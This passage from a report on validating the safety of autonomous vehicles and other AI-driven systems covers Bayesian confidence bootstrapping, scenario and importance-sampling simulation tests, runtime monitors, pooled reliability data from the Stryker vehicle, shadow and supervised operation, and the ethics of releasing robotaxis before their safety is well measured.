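Bishop and colleagues give an example with test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no mishap in each further period. That rate is not zero, but it adds no more than about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so the table still applies approximately, and each further period can be three times as long as the mishap-free driving before it.

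The developer runs one car in the first month. If nothing goes wrong, three cars can run in the second month and nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39. Nine cars would complete those in 4.3 months. The limit applies to total driving, so doubling the fleet halves the time before the next review.

The first month is different because no safe operation has come before it, so the assessor has only the prior, which supports about 80% confidence. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, the chance of a mishap is at most about 1% if the 80% belief is right and at worst 100% if it is wrong, so the total risk is at most about 21%. The 10% limits on later steps cannot simply be added up, because each assumes that everything has gone safely so far. An authority that finds 21% too high needs stronger evidence before the first car starts.

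A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. In another example, five vehicles work for two years in a controlled setting such as a mine and complete 120 vehicle-months of safe operation. With P = 0.92 and 95% confidence required, that supports 600 more vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use these up, but a fleet that grows by ten vehicles a month would take only about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it always has at least 15.4 months of supported operation left. If the fleet keeps growing by the same number of vehicles each month, total operation rises with the square of time, and the supported period approaches √(k + 1) − 1 times the time since production began, or about 1.45 times for k = 5.

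Like the zero-failure bound, the calculation assumes that the vehicles and their working conditions stay the same. It also no longer applies after a mishap, since one mishap proves that the system has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues defend this limitation for early operation because, if the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 strongly suggests that the car does not meet it.

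But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target. The method therefore suits the early months of a robotaxi service, or the whole life of a small fleet of mine trucks or driverless metro trains. Bishop and colleagues leave to future research the stage when a few accidents have happened, but too few for ordinary statistics.

### How much rests on the prior

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the prior, which is hard to justify. For 95% confidence in safe operation over a period 100 times as long as the safe past, P has to be about 95% to begin with. In the driverless car example, the optimistic assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving only have to roughly double the odds. The sceptical assessor needs almost seven times as many miles to reach the same conclusion.

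Past projects rarely support such strong beliefs. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently safe system in each of n projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about the method. With the same uniform prior as before, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight successes in eight projects, and each success takes a long operating record to confirm. The new system also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

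Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and found little improvement. They complain that engineers still did not record how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Some systems have gone into use with serious faults despite expensive checks. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments before operation that went badly wrong.

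Bishop and colleagues accept that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", but say it shows how much prior belief each step needs, and that short steps need much less. A 50% prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults is enough for 95% confidence that it will operate safely for a further period one-fifth as long as its past safe operation. They also argue that nobody would approve even a small trial without some confidence that the system was reasonably safe.

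The point about short steps is the stronger of the two. People who approve a trial may well be confident, but their confidence may not be justified. Bishop and colleagues treat the question of how much confidence verification should produce as a separate problem.

Leaving the prior out of the calculation does not avoid the problem either. Western civil aviation regulators ask for evidence that the developer followed good practice, not for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Anyone who concludes from such evidence that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours is relying on an unstated belief about what good practice achieves. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and, separately, for independent checks that include statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini see a benefit in stating probabilities explicitly, because doing so can reveal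 how limited the grounds for confidence are.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a part of the car that engineers can verify more easily, such as a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning. Bishop and colleagues think this could work for vehicles in simple, controlled environments. They are more doubtful about cars on public roads, where a simple monitor may not recognise every dangerous situation.

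## Evidence from tests and simulation before use

Much of an assessor's prior has to come from tests and simulation. In a controlled test, engineers can choose the situation, repeat it, decide beforehand what the correct action is, and use a dummy instead of a child. But they also leave out some situations, often without noticing, so someone has to justify inferring the failure rate in use from the test results.

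### Testing chosen scenarios

A scenario test puts the system into a defined situation, such as another car cutting into its lane, and varies the details. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, choose the details by risk. They describe each cut-in by its two main variables, the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They then grade each case by how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins. High-risk cases need braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses. They test more of the riskier cases and exclude the two extremes, where the car has almost nothing to do or where no car could avoid the crash.

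In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tried the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The testers ran each case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any run. It passed six of the 14 driving skills tested. It avoided collisions in all 36 cut-in cases but overreacted in 81% of them. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk, and it collided in 2.6% of unprotected left turns.

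None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the testers did not choose cases in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a taxi faces 100 cut-in tests, with these results:

| Type of cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Test cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.9% | 40 | 0 |
| Medium | 1% | 30 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 30 | 6 |

The taxi passes 93% of the tests. To estimate its failure rate on real cut-ins, an assessor multiplies each group's share of traffic by its failure rate in the tests and adds the results. Here, 0.01 × 1/30 + 0.001 × 6/30 gives about one failure in 1,900 cut-ins. Replacing the 30 hard cases with easy ones would raise the pass rate to 99% without making the taxi any safer.

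Even the weighted figure is less certain than it looks. Forty easy cases without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to 7.2% in that group, at 95% confidence. Because easy cut-ins make up almost all the traffic, the tests alone cannot rule out a failure on about one cut-in in 14. Engineers usually dismiss this possibility because they judge that the design can handle easy cases, but for learned software that judgement can be wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

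They attach a confidence level to each skill that a car passes. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they count fewer cases as similar when the case is hard. They add cases until the passed cases and those similar to them cover enough of the range. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure among the similar cases to zero. That may be reasonable for a simple braking rule, but learned software can fail abruptly between two cases that it passes, and the confidence level would not reflect this.

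The team also ran ten cases on the real track with a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software, and the car passed all ten. The team wanted only to show that outsiders can test a commercial car this way, and ten cases are enough for that. But even ten randomly chosen cases without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 26%.

### Making rare events frequent

Testers can estimate a crash rate by simulating whole trips in realistic traffic, but almost all of those trips are uneventful. They can use importance sampling to simulate dangerous events far more often than they really occur, then weight each result to correct for this.

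If a taxi meets a dangerous cut-in on one trip in 10,000 and crashes in 10% of those, it crashes on one trip in 100,000. Testers using ordinary simulated traffic would need 100,000 trips on average to see one crash. They can instead put the cut-in into half of all trips and weight each of those trips by the cut-in's real probability divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 trips, they can expect about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5%, but adding up the weights of the crashes and dividing by the number of trips gives 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value, and ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million trips for the same precision.

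In general, if p(x) is the probability of a trip x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate after n trips is

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

No single variable controls how dangerous real traffic is, so testers have to decide which vehicle should do what, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make these choices in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The simulated vehicles around the test car mostly drive like the people in recorded data, but now and then one makes a hostile move, with a probability the network learned. Most moments of driving carry no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this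 removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the data made no progress.

Feng and colleagues' basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed on about one drive in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic and about one in 310 among the trained vehicles. After reweighting, the two sets of results agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 among the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. The factor was similar, at 2,370, on a simulated German roundabout. Across all their experiments, they claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

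They call the method unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repeats of the whole exercise would equal the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The estimate from a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose the taxi in the example above has another, unsuspected fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in 100,000, so the taxi's true crash rate is two in 100,000. Only about 500 of the 1,000 test trips are ordinary, so there is a 99.5% chance that the fault never appears and the testers report half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of runs, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Feng and colleagues also got an underestimate when they let the network generate its own training data, and they switched to a fixed way of generating it.

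Liu and colleagues used a related method for complete laps of the simulated Mcity. At each moment, their program scores the possible moves of every nearby vehicle by how likely a human driver is to make them and how likely they are to cause a crash. The vehicle with the highest score then challenges the test car. The estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving, so the program concentrates on situations that people find hard and may miss those that are hard only for the software.

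After about 3,500 attempted laps, they estimated that Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. They also found faults they had not been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged in, hit an internal error and stayed stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after hearing about it. The experiment is better evidence that the method finds faults than that it can measure very low crash rates. Measuring such a high rate to the precision that Feng and colleagues required would take only about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic.

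*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises these methods for commonly relying on simplified random models of traffic, which can make the simulation less realistic. It proposes instead searching over the full paths of the surrounding vehicles and penalising paths that stray too far from normal driving.

### What the simulator leaves out

Reweighting corrects for the changes that testers make to the simulated traffic. It does nothing about the differences between simulated traffic and real streets.

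One check is to simulate human drivers and compare their crashes with real ones. In the simulated Mcity, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if Liu and colleagues had not tuned the simulation towards it. Simulated drivers crash when they fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle or make a similar error, and the team repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crashes matched the records. A stricter check would be to freeze the simulator and use it to predict crashes in another town. The team had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

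They also installed Autoware in a real car, which drove alone on the track among virtual vehicles. They describe its crashes as consistent with the simulation, which is a looser check than comparing crash rates. This kind of track test can reveal errors in the simulated steering and braking, but not in the simulated drivers, because the virtual vehicles come from the same simulation. In both settings, the team also bypassed the car's perception and gave the software the exact position of every object. The estimate of one crash in 330 miles therefore includes no crash in which a camera missed a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues name the sensors and human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

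If the simulator lacks a hazard, running it for longer only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong crash rate. Engineers need real driving to set a limit on how often situations missing from the simulator occur. Suppose a test fleet drives a million real miles, and its engineers find that the simulator could have reproduced every situation the cars met. By the zero-failure bound, they can be 95% confident that missing situations occur no more than three times per million miles. If every one led to a crash, they could add up to as many crashes per mile as human drivers have in the Michigan data. To support a lower limit on added crashes, the engineers need more real miles or a reason to believe that the car would avoid crashing in most of these situations.

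### A small component that can overrule the rest

A runtime monitor may supply such a reason. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design in which a learned "doer" proposes a path and a "checker" tests the path against a safety condition. If the path fails, the car can switch to a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

Engineers can verify the checker without understanding the doer. For example, the checker might enforce the rule that a car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see is clear. Enforcing this rule takes little code, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the code enforces it whatever the doer proposes. Unlike road tests of the doer, the proof does not depend on a sample of situations, and it still holds after the developer retrains the doer.

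The advantage comes from the proof, because statistical tests of the separate parts save less testing than they seem to. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous proposal on one demand in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these. The car then fails on one demand in ten million, and demonstrating this directly would take about 30 million demands handled safely. Testing the parts separately would take 30,000 demands for the doer and 3,000 for the checker, but the checker's 3,000 must all be dangerous proposals, and the doer needs about 30 million demands to produce that many. Engineers can use artificial dangerous proposals instead, but then they have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

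The checker and the doer are also likely to fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose 5% of the doer's dangerous proposals occur because the cameras miss an obstacle. If the checker uses the same list of obstacles, it will approve all of these proposals, and the car will fail about once in 200,000 demands, 50 times the rate calculated by multiplication. The separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed failed together in much the same way. Giving the checker a separate sensor helps, except when fog blinds both sensors.

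The proof depends on assumptions, such as how well the tyres grip the road. On ice, the car will need more room than the rule allows. Liu and colleagues warn that the fallback can also be dangerous, because braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause rear-end crashes.

A monitor's performance is also hard to judge from records. When a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, so the answer again depends on a simulation. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If only ten of those decisions involved any danger, the monitor missed a fifth of the dangers, even though it had only two misses in 50,000 decisions.

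### Pooling different tests: the Stryker study

A developer usually has results from several kinds of test, none of them large enough on its own. The reliability assessment of the Stryker, an American armoured vehicle with several variants on a common chassis, is a well-documented example of combining such results. The Stryker has a human crew, and the failures assessed were breakdowns, but an autonomous system poses the same statistical problem.

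The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that take a vehicle out of service or stop it from entering service. In the developmental tests of 2003, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,470 miles. In the two-week operational test, with typical users at the controls, they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 980 miles. Defense Department analysts normally use only the operational data, because those conditions are closest to real use. But when they divide these data among the eight variants, some variants have very few aborts to analyse. The National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation and Methods of Combining Test Information* (2004) therefore called for using developmental and field data as well.

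*Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) combines data from developmental and operational tests in a hierarchical model. Each variant has its own typical distance between aborts. The model treats these distances as draws from one common distribution, so data from the other variants help estimate the distance for a variant with few aborts. A single factor, the same for all variants, converts developmental distances into operational ones. Bayesian updating estimates all these quantities together. The estimated factor was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.26, so operational use probably shortened the distance between aborts, but the data are also consistent with no change or an increase.

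| Variant | Operational miles and aborts | Average miles between aborts, operational data only (95% interval) | The same, after pooling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 miles, 1 abort | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Fire support vehicle | 2,306 miles, 1 abort | 2,306 (414 to 91,082) | 2,114 (994 to 4,247) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 1,967 miles, no aborts | No estimate (at least 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
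| Infantry carrier | 29,982 miles, 35 aborts | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 3,771 miles, 13 aborts | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

Pooling helps most where there were few aborts. The new estimate for the commander's vehicle is much more plausible than the old one, because no commander's vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test and the variant averaged about 2,200 miles between aborts in developmental testing. The medical vehicle had no aborts and no developmental test, so its estimate comes almost entirely from the other variants' data.

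The result for the engineer squad vehicle is more troubling. On the operational data alone, it missed the requirement, since even the top of its interval was 545 miles. After pooling, its estimate doubled and the interval included 1,000. Part of the rise comes from a change in the failure model, because the operational-only figures assume a constant abort rate while the pooled ones let the rate vary with distance since the last abort. But keeping the constant rate and pooling with one common factor would still raise the estimate from 290 to about 410 miles. This variant averaged 717 miles between aborts in development, so its reliability fell more in operational use than that of the other variants overall, and the model treats much of the extra loss as chance. With only 13 aborts, it may have been chance, or it may have been a real weakness of the kind that operational tests are meant to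 find.

The general objection to pooling is that it combines unlike tests. The two phases had different roads, drivers and mission lengths, and Dickinson and colleagues note that vehicle reliability typically drops by 20 to 50% in operational tests. A single factor can account for such a drop only if the drop affects every variant equally.

An analyst can also mistake an assumption for a finding. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman pooled data from three test phases of a fictional combat vehicle, using a model in which repairs between phases could only improve reliability. The pooled analysis showed all four variants of the vehicle improving across the phases, but separate analyses of each phase showed improvement in only two variants. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement was an assumption of the model, and they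 recommend testing how much the results depend on such assumptions.

Pooling is harder to justify for systems that learn. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different aims and work at different levels of realism, and that a model's behaviour changes when its training data change. By contrast, the Stryker's design hardly changed between late development and the operational test, and the two phases produced 199 aborts from which to estimate the conversion factor. If a system has had no serious accident in either phase, the analyst cannot use the data to estimate how results from a track or a simulator convert into results in the field. The analyst then has to assume a factor and report how much the conclusion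 changes under less favourable ones.

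## Evidence from restricted, supervised and shadow use

Only real use can show how far results from a track or a simulator carry over to the field. A developer can begin real use before there is much reason to trust the system, as long as something limits the harm it can do. The developer can restrict the system to its safest task, have a person ready to take over, or run it in shadow mode, in which the system records what it would have done in a real situation but is not allowed to act. Each of these limits makes the evidence less complete.

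### A ladder borrowed from medical training

Porter and colleagues wrote their proposal for systems that are too dangerous to test realistically and too hard to simulate convincingly, such as the robot neurosurgeon. They point out that hospitals have the same problem when training human neurosurgeons. A new resident performs low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. The resident may not yet perform riskier procedures, but the supervisor can ask what the resident would do for the patient they are seeing. Residents who do well get less supervision on the simple tasks and start on harder ones under close supervision.

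Porter and colleagues call the machine version "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". The developer first builds the full set of skills. Testers then choose the least risky capability that would be useful on its own, put it through a formal operational test, and approve the system for that capability only. While the system does this work, in the field or in exercises, its software also computes and stores the decisions it would make with the capabilities it is not yet approved to use. Evaluators review these decisions as a supervisor reviews a resident's answers. If the decisions are good enough, the system may use the next capability under supervision, and the cycle repeats with riskier tasks and less supervision.

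Their example is an autonomous fighter aircraft that testers first approve only for reconnaissance. On these flights, the aircraft records when and how it would have made electronic attacks on enemy equipment. If those decisions prove sound, testers can approve electronic attack on the condition that a human authorises each engagement. They can relax that condition in later steps.

Residents learn as they go, but testers can freeze the machine's software so that all the stored decisions come from one version. If developers later change part of the decision-making, testers have to recheck that the capabilities they already approved still work.

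Military programmes also add capabilities one by one because the later ones are unfinished. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, propose a process in which the next capability already exists in its production form and lacks only approval. Shadow decisions depend on this, since an unbuilt capability cannot record what it would have done.

Evidence from restricted, supervised and shadow use depends on the system recording its own decisions and the conditions in which it made them. Porter and colleagues see no other feasible way to use field data, and they recommend a "built-in infrastructure for recording data". This includes connections inside the software that capture internal states as well as actions, and secure ways to collect, transmit and store the results. Early on, testers do not know which variables matter and may have to record all of them. Later, a core set may be enough, although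 an accident investigation or an update may require others.

Engineers can add these connections far more easily to a system made of separate modules than to one large network. Security matters too, because an enemy who could read the data might partly reverse-engineer the system, and one who could alter the data might corrupt its training or evaluation. Porter and colleagues therefore want recording in the formal requirements from the start.

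The comparison with residents is weakest when a system moves from one task to the next. Seeing a resident handle simple cases well tells a supervisor something about how that person will handle harder ones, but an aircraft's good record in reconnaissance is much weaker evidence about its judgement in an attack. Confidence bootstrapping does not solve this problem, because it extends the same operation, and a new task has no record of safe operation. The case for moving up to a new task therefore depends mainly on the shadow decisions and on the earlier tests of the new capability.

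In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a similar staged approach, which it calls task-based certification. Testers judge whether the system can perform a whole mission task, instead of checking each written requirement. They break complex tasks into subtasks, set a measure of success for each, such as accuracy or time to completion, and withhold certification for tasks in which the system has not yet proved trustworthy. The Department warns that realistic scenarios and good measures take a lot of time and money to develop, and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective. It also expects certification standards to evolve, so certificates issued years apart may reflect different standards.

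The guidebook gives no example of a programme that has used task-based certification. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, has done something similar on public roads, but it kept the task the same and reduced supervision. By early 2020, its service near Phoenix, Arizona, was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and 5 to 10% of them had no human driver. Regulators have also issued permits in stages, which a later section covers.

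### What a shadow record leaves out

Shadow mode works best for judgements that are right or wrong whatever happens next, such as whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. Evaluators can compare the stored judgement with what the object turned out to be. Actions are harder to assess because a shadow decision has no effect, so nobody sees what it would have led to.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of why it is hard to work out what would have happened if a human operator had not taken over. An automated car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. The software would have slowed much more. If analysts insert this slower car into the recording, the vehicle behind may appear to drive into it, because its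 real driver had no reason to brake. To find out whether the cars would have crashed, the analysts need to model how that driver would have reacted.

The recording becomes less useful over longer periods. Suppose shadow software makes one driving decision per second, and each decision has an independent 1% chance of differing from the human driver's. There is a 45% chance that the two differ at least once in the first minute. After they differ, the recording may show a situation that the software would never have been in.

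This is a serious limitation for the fighter aircraft. An enemy under electronic attack will respond, and the aircraft will then have to deal with that response. A reconnaissance flight can test the decision to attack but not the decisions that follow. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 sound shadow decisions in a row would suggest that no more than about one first move in 1,000 is bad, but they would not bound the rate of failed missions.

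Evaluators also need a way to decide which shadow decisions were sound. Comparing them with what the human did takes little effort, but if the two disagree, either the software or the human could be wrong, and agreement could mean that both made the same mistake. Porter and colleagues mention that Tesla was using a method it called "shadow testing", which was partly similar to their proposal.

### What supervisors hide

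Under supervision, the software does act, and other people react to it. But a good supervisor steps in just before the failures that evaluators most need to count. If operators prevent nine crashes out of ten, a car that would crash once in 100,000 miles on its own will crash once in a million miles under supervision.

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo tried to identify these hidden crashes. In 2019, the company's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators on board. For each operator takeover, the researchers simulated what would have happened without it. They gave the simulated car the real car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment, fed in the recorded sensor data, and ran the same software version the car had been using. A newer version could have given misleadingly good results, because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it.

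The researchers then checked whether the simulated car overlapped another road user's recorded position. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a realistic delay. If the two still touched, the researchers estimated how severe the contact would have been.

They added 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. In total, they counted 47 contacts, including very minor ones.

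| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators changed the mix of crashes as well as the number. Among the actual contacts, the main problem was other drivers hitting the cars from behind. When the simulated contacts are included, angled crashes are almost as common as rear-end ones, as one would expect, because an operator can brake for a driver who runs a stop sign but can do little about the car behind. On similar American roads, angled crashes make up about 24% of fatal crashes, compared with 5% for rear-end crashes. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

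These results depend heavily on the simulation. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which means there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of them, it missed about 27 contacts, almost as many as it found. The researchers also used a single response for each situation, although real drivers vary. If a following driver would brake in time in 95% of cases, this method counts no crash, but 200 such cases would produce about ten crashes. The method can also overcount, by recording a full crash where one was only likely. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

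The best check would be to compare the prediction with driverless operation, but the cars drove only 65,000 driverless miles, which is far too few. The supervised cars had about 7.5 contacts per million miles counting both actual and simulated contacts, and about three counting only actual ones. Over 65,000 miles, the higher rate would produce about 0.5 contacts on average and the lower rate about 0.2. The driverless cars had one, when another car hit a Waymo from behind, which is consistent with either rate.

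Counting takeovers as failures would be just as misleading. Supervisors took over at least once every 230 miles or so, but Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of these takeovers were for safety reasons. Supervisors can also miss the failures they are there to prevent. In 2018, an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian.

### Release on a reasonable expectation of safety

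Koopman and Wagner would allow release on a reasonable expectation of safety rather than high confidence, but only if the developer can show a "positive trust balance". Its four elements are validation, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and safety culture.

For validation, the developer must have done as much analysis, simulation and testing as reasonably practicable, and the results must support the expectation that the car will be acceptably safe. Engineering rigour requires evidence about how the developer built the car. Its conventional software should follow established safety standards. Good practice in machine learning is less settled, but some practices are known to be bad, such as training a system on the same data later used to test its safety. Koopman and Wagner accept that good practice does not guarantee a safe car, but they think it is hard to justify expecting a car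 to be safe when the practice was questionable.

The developer has to set up feedback before the first car goes into service, using measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. For example, if the case relies on the car keeping a certain distance from cyclists, the developer can count how often it gets closer. Traditional recalls happen only after a clear pattern of crashes, but under this approach the developer must investigate every incident, including near misses, and fix the causes. This only helps if near misses are much more common than crashes. If there are 100 near misses for every crash, a fleet that averages one crash a year will have about two near misses a week to learn from.

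A sound safety culture keeps the developer from abusing the other three elements. Koopman and Wagner rule out releasing a poor product on the grounds that later updates can fix it, or neglecting well-known software practices on the grounds that machine learning is still immature.

Before release, outsiders can check the validation, the engineering and whether the feedback system works, but they cannot know whether the company will restrict a profitable service when warning signs appear. Koopman and Wagner's approach relies on the company's commitment to do so to make up for the missing confidence, but they do not say how wide the error bars may be at release or how many near misses should stop the fleet. A regulator who adopted the approach would have to set both limits in advance.

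### Who bears the risk of learning

Any such release exposes the public to a risk that nobody has measured well. The best-known argument for accepting this risk is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths over several decades, comparing the release of automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to over half a million more deaths.

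RAND's summary, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040, reach 80% of miles in 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars save more lives partly because people start adopting them 20 years sooner, and partly because RAND assumed that more miles on the road lead to faster improvement.

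Koopman and Wagner point out that the model also assumes everyone knows how safe the cars are on the day of release. In practice, a developer who expects a car to be 10% safer may release one that is 10% more dangerous. RAND acknowledges that no accepted way exists to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and suggests releasing cars somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving company at the time, and states that neither he nor the company influenced the study.

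By Kalra and Paddock's figures, if the cars are 10% more dangerous than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths takes roughly 50 billion miles of driving. A fleet that does 5% of American driving would cover that distance in about four months and cause about 55 extra deaths. A smaller fleet would take longer but cause about the same number of extra deaths before anyone could detect the problem.

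Starting with a small fleet helps much more when the cars are far more dangerous than expected. If they were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, a fleet of 100 cars would cause about three deaths in 15 months, compared with about 0.3 for human drivers over the same distance, which would be enough to raise the alarm. If the same cars did 5% of American driving, they would kill about 44 people a day, compared with about four for human drivers.

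RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility of allowing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers. More people would die at first, but early use might improve the cars so quickly that it saves lives overall. By contrast, a German government ethics commission held in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justified only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers.

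Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply to Kalra and Groves that risk can be unfairly distributed even when the total is lower. For example, present road users may face extra danger for the benefit of future ones. That benefit is also uncertain, so policymakers have to decide how heavily to discount it.

Risk can also move between groups of people who are alive now. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. If these robotaxis replaced all the cars in a city with 60 road deaths a year, ten of them pedestrians, total deaths could fall to 30, but all 30 would be pedestrians. Koopman would treat safety as a set of separate limits, so that a large gain for passengers could not offset a substantial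 increase in risk to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report that also recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

They also question where a 10% improvement comes from. Suppose all automated cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The braking could account for the whole improvement while the driving software makes each car more dangerous than it would be with a human driver and the same braking. In that case, fitting the braking to human-driven cars would save more lives than releasing the software.

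None of these objections shows that waiting is safer. If the cars are safer than human drivers for every group, each year of delay leads to deaths that an earlier release would have prevented, and the people who die did not consent to the delay either. The objections are strongest when the benefits of a release are uncertain and its risks fall mainly on people outside the car.

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) regard public tests as experiments on unsuspecting people and borrow three requirements from medical ethics. Developers should seek more robust informed consent, including by telling people that they are subjects of an experiment that could harm them. They should keep existing safeguards in place, as doctors must continue to provide the standard of care during a trial. They should also report harmful events more fully,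 so that the public can scrutinise the experiment and someone can stop it if necessary.

In the blog post *Experiments and Consent*, jefftk (2019) responds that most fields outside medicine and academia do not require or even expect informed consent, and that organisations run experiments all the time. This describes common practice accurately, but many of those experiments could not kill anyone. A stronger reply is that individual consent is impractical on a public road, because a city cannot ask every pedestrian, and a single refusal would either stop the test or be ignored.

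An elected authority can consent on the public's behalf, but the people most at risk may have voted against it. The comparison with medical residents also fails here, because a patient can often refuse treatment by a resident and expects to benefit from the operation, while a pedestrian cannot choose which cars drive past and may never ride in one. The other two requirements are easier to meet. A developer can leave a car's emergency braking switched on during tests, and a regulator can require public incident reports and decide before the test begins what would stop it.

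## What the field record of robotaxis shows

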